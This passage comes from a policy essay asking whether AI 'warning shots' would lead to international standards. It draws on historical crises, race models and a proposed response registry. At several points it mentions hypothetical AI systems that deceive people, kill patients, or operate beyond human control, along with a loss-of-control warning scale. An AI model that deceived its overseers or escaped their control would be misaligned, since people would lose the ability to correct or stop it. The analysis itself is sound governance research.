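| Failure inside a company | No | Probably not | Yes, by the company | Only if told | Weak | None unless disclosed |

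The AI failures most likely to produce common international standards would mostly lead to industry-specific rules. The failure that would provide the most evidence about whether companies can control their most advanced models is also the easiest to conceal.

### Could a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis may lead to rules if governments have prepared for it. Crises shorten the time for decisions and make them harder for opponents to block. The paper therefore recommends agreeing on "red lines" in advance, drafting treaties in parts that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis, and giving AI safety institutes formal emergency roles. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are often reluctant to act on a forecast, but that after an incident advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened.

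Chernobyl and SARS both support the advice to prepare. One of the paper's examples also supports preparing, but it doesn't support the claim that a crisis is needed. American officials had drafted limits on HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, years before governments adopted such limits in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The draft was useful because governments changed their positions, which they did without an HFC disaster.

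The newsletter analysis that listed five conditions for agreement, however, concludes that AI warning shots may not readily lead to international agreements, because their causes will often be unclear, the major powers are rivals, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. It predicts narrow responses to particular incidents instead, which is what happened in 2026. The lack of an IAEA equivalent matters less in finance, where regulators wouldn't have to build anything new.

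*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Its examples include the League of Nations and the United Nations, which followed the two world wars. This plausibly explains how governments rebuild the international order, but it is less convincing for technical standards, which need much less political change. Chesterman also acknowledges that governments acted swiftly on ozone.

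### Who would recognize a warning shot?

Critics of this hope doubt that the lesson of a disaster would be clear. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power outage, another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would confirm, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next.

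A reader's comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." When an AI system tries and fails to deceive someone, the same facts can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor bug to another.

Past cases partly support Elmore. Europeans had worried about fallout since the weapons tests, so in 1986 they already understood why radiation in the rain was dangerous. Scientists had argued about CFCs for eleven years before they announced the ozone hole. But the public didn't always need this preparation. After Herstatt, a few central bankers understood the problem and set up a committee while most voters paid no attention. Preparing officials and technical experts may be enough for a narrow standard, but a costly one that needs votes in many parliaments probably requires the public understanding that Elmore wants to build.

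Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, raise a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A disaster that leaves people able to respond would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, for example, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against epidemics.

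The historical cases support the worry about drawing the wrong lessons, though they can't test the claim about what a superintelligent AI would do. After Herstatt, central banks created a committee that ignored the payment problem the bank's failure had exposed. Regulators responding to an AI-driven crash would naturally regulate trading. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak.

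The description of the reaction to earlier AI warning signs as a "collective shrug" is now out of date. Australia began planning a regulator after an intrusion that did no known harm. This shows that a government can take a small failure seriously, though it doesn't refute doubts about an international response.

Rivalry could also weaken the effect of a warning that everyone understands. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. In that model, learning that the disaster would be worse than they thought gives neither side a reason to let the other lead.

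Suppose winning such a race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth 10, and each side expects to lose 40 from a possible disaster whoever wins. The winner then ends up with 60 and the loser with −30. If a warning shot convinces both that the expected loss is really 80, those totals fall to 20 and −70. Winning is still better than losing by 90, so neither will slow down alone. But if each has an even chance of winning, the expected value of the race to each country falls from 15 to −25. Both would now rather stop together, provided each could check that the other had stopped.

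In this example, a warning shot makes an agreement worth having, though it doesn't end the race. But in the model, a warning shot can also speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival to avoid disaster. The paper concludes that a warning is decisive only if it leads to measures that change the payoffs, such as liability for whoever causes the harm.

### Coordination before any disaster

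Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance can't rely on learning from accidents, as earlier safety regimes did over decades, because failures may become more severe and leave less time to respond. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little on working with others when prevention fails. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

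Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would say in advance how they would respond to specific scenarios. The reasoning comes partly from climate experiments in which players have to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know exactly how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it. With a registry, each participant would know what the others planned to do, though still not where the danger begins in AI.

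Some governments have begun to rehearse for AI incidents. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A government can use such exercises to find weaknesses in its own plans. The problem Mengesha describes is harder because organizations that may distrust one another have to coordinate.

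The 1985 nuclear guidelines helped negotiators draft two conventions within weeks, but they didn't make the Soviet government warn anyone when Chernobyl exploded. A registry would probably have the same strengths and limits. Mengesha also recognizes that triggers set too loosely destroy trust by causing too many false alarms, while triggers set too strictly let harm build up unnoticed.

Others think fear of a future disaster could be enough to produce the rules themselves. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives weren't at risk, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

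The nuclear comparison gives reasons both for and against expecting cooperation, because understanding a danger can start a race as easily as stop one. American leaders understood the danger early, and fear that Germany would build a bomb first helped persuade them to build their own. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on how to do it.

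Countries have cooperated on AI to some extent without a disaster prompting them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits growing fear of losing control for the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and for the network of AI safety institutes that followed. Chesterman notes that the mood soon changed. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Fear has led to forums and declarations, but not yet to common standards.

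Governments still disagree about whether to set common international standards for AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked countries in September to set common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary said his country would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The White House science adviser rejected new global governance structures. The G20 helped strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, but its members had just suffered the losses that the new rules addressed.

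### If the first visible harm can't be undone

Waiting for visible harm works only if someone can still respond to it. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Yvette Cooper, Britain's previous foreign secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. Hiroshima was a terrible harm, but governments survived it and could still negotiate. If the first unmistakable AI disaster left humans unable to regain control, governments could not respond by negotiating common standards.

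The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level scale of warning signs. Measurable harm first appears at level 4. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain the damage. A government that waits for measurable harm would therefore have only level 4 in which to correct the problem. The scale doesn't predict how long level 4 would last, which could be years or hours.

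The historical cases can't show how often a first disaster leaves no government able to respond, because governments were still there to respond in every one of them. Ozone depletion comes closest to the situation that worries Cooper. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so delay would have committed the world to years of further damage. Governments agreed on cuts before they had proof of what caused the Antarctic hole.

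Rules written without evidence may target the wrong danger. Chesterman, following the technology scholar David Collingridge, describes this as a dilemma in which acting early is easier but relies on guesses, while waiting makes the risks clearer but the remedies more expensive. International health regulations that covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever did not help against SARS. AI rules drafted today could similarly focus on a danger that turns out to be minor and use up the political support needed to address a serious one.

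A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000. Rules written now have a 40% chance of preventing it, because nobody knows exactly what to prevent. Rules written after a smaller visible failure have a 90% chance. Let $q$ be the probability that the catastrophe comes first, with no smaller failure to learn from. The expected loss from waiting is

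$$1000q + 100(1-q)$$

Governments could instead act now and improve the rules after any smaller failure. Their expected loss would be

$$600q + 100(1-q)$$

Acting early saves $400q$. If the early rules cost 40, they are worth having when $q$ is above 10%. But if bad early rules prove hard to change and reduce the later rules' chance of success from 90% to 80%, $q$ has to be above 28%. Nobody has good evidence for the value of $q$, but governments can lower this threshold by making rules easier to revise.

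Scientists took this approach to genetic engineering. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before anyone had been hurt. The strict guidelines that the United States issued in 1976 were partly misdirected, but it relaxed them within a few years as evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

The reply is weakest against rules whose main purpose is to collect evidence. Europe began monitoring acid rain before governments agreed on who was responsible, and the measurements later allowed better-targeted emissions cuts. AI equivalents would include keeping records of what agents do, sharing reports of near misses between companies and letting outside evaluators examine internal models. These measures would be useful whichever danger turned out to be the most serious, and they would make a failure inside a company harder to hide. They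 wouldn't stop a catastrophe that came without warning signs. Preventing one would require limits on what companies may build or run, which governments have found the hardest kind of standard to accept without visible harm.
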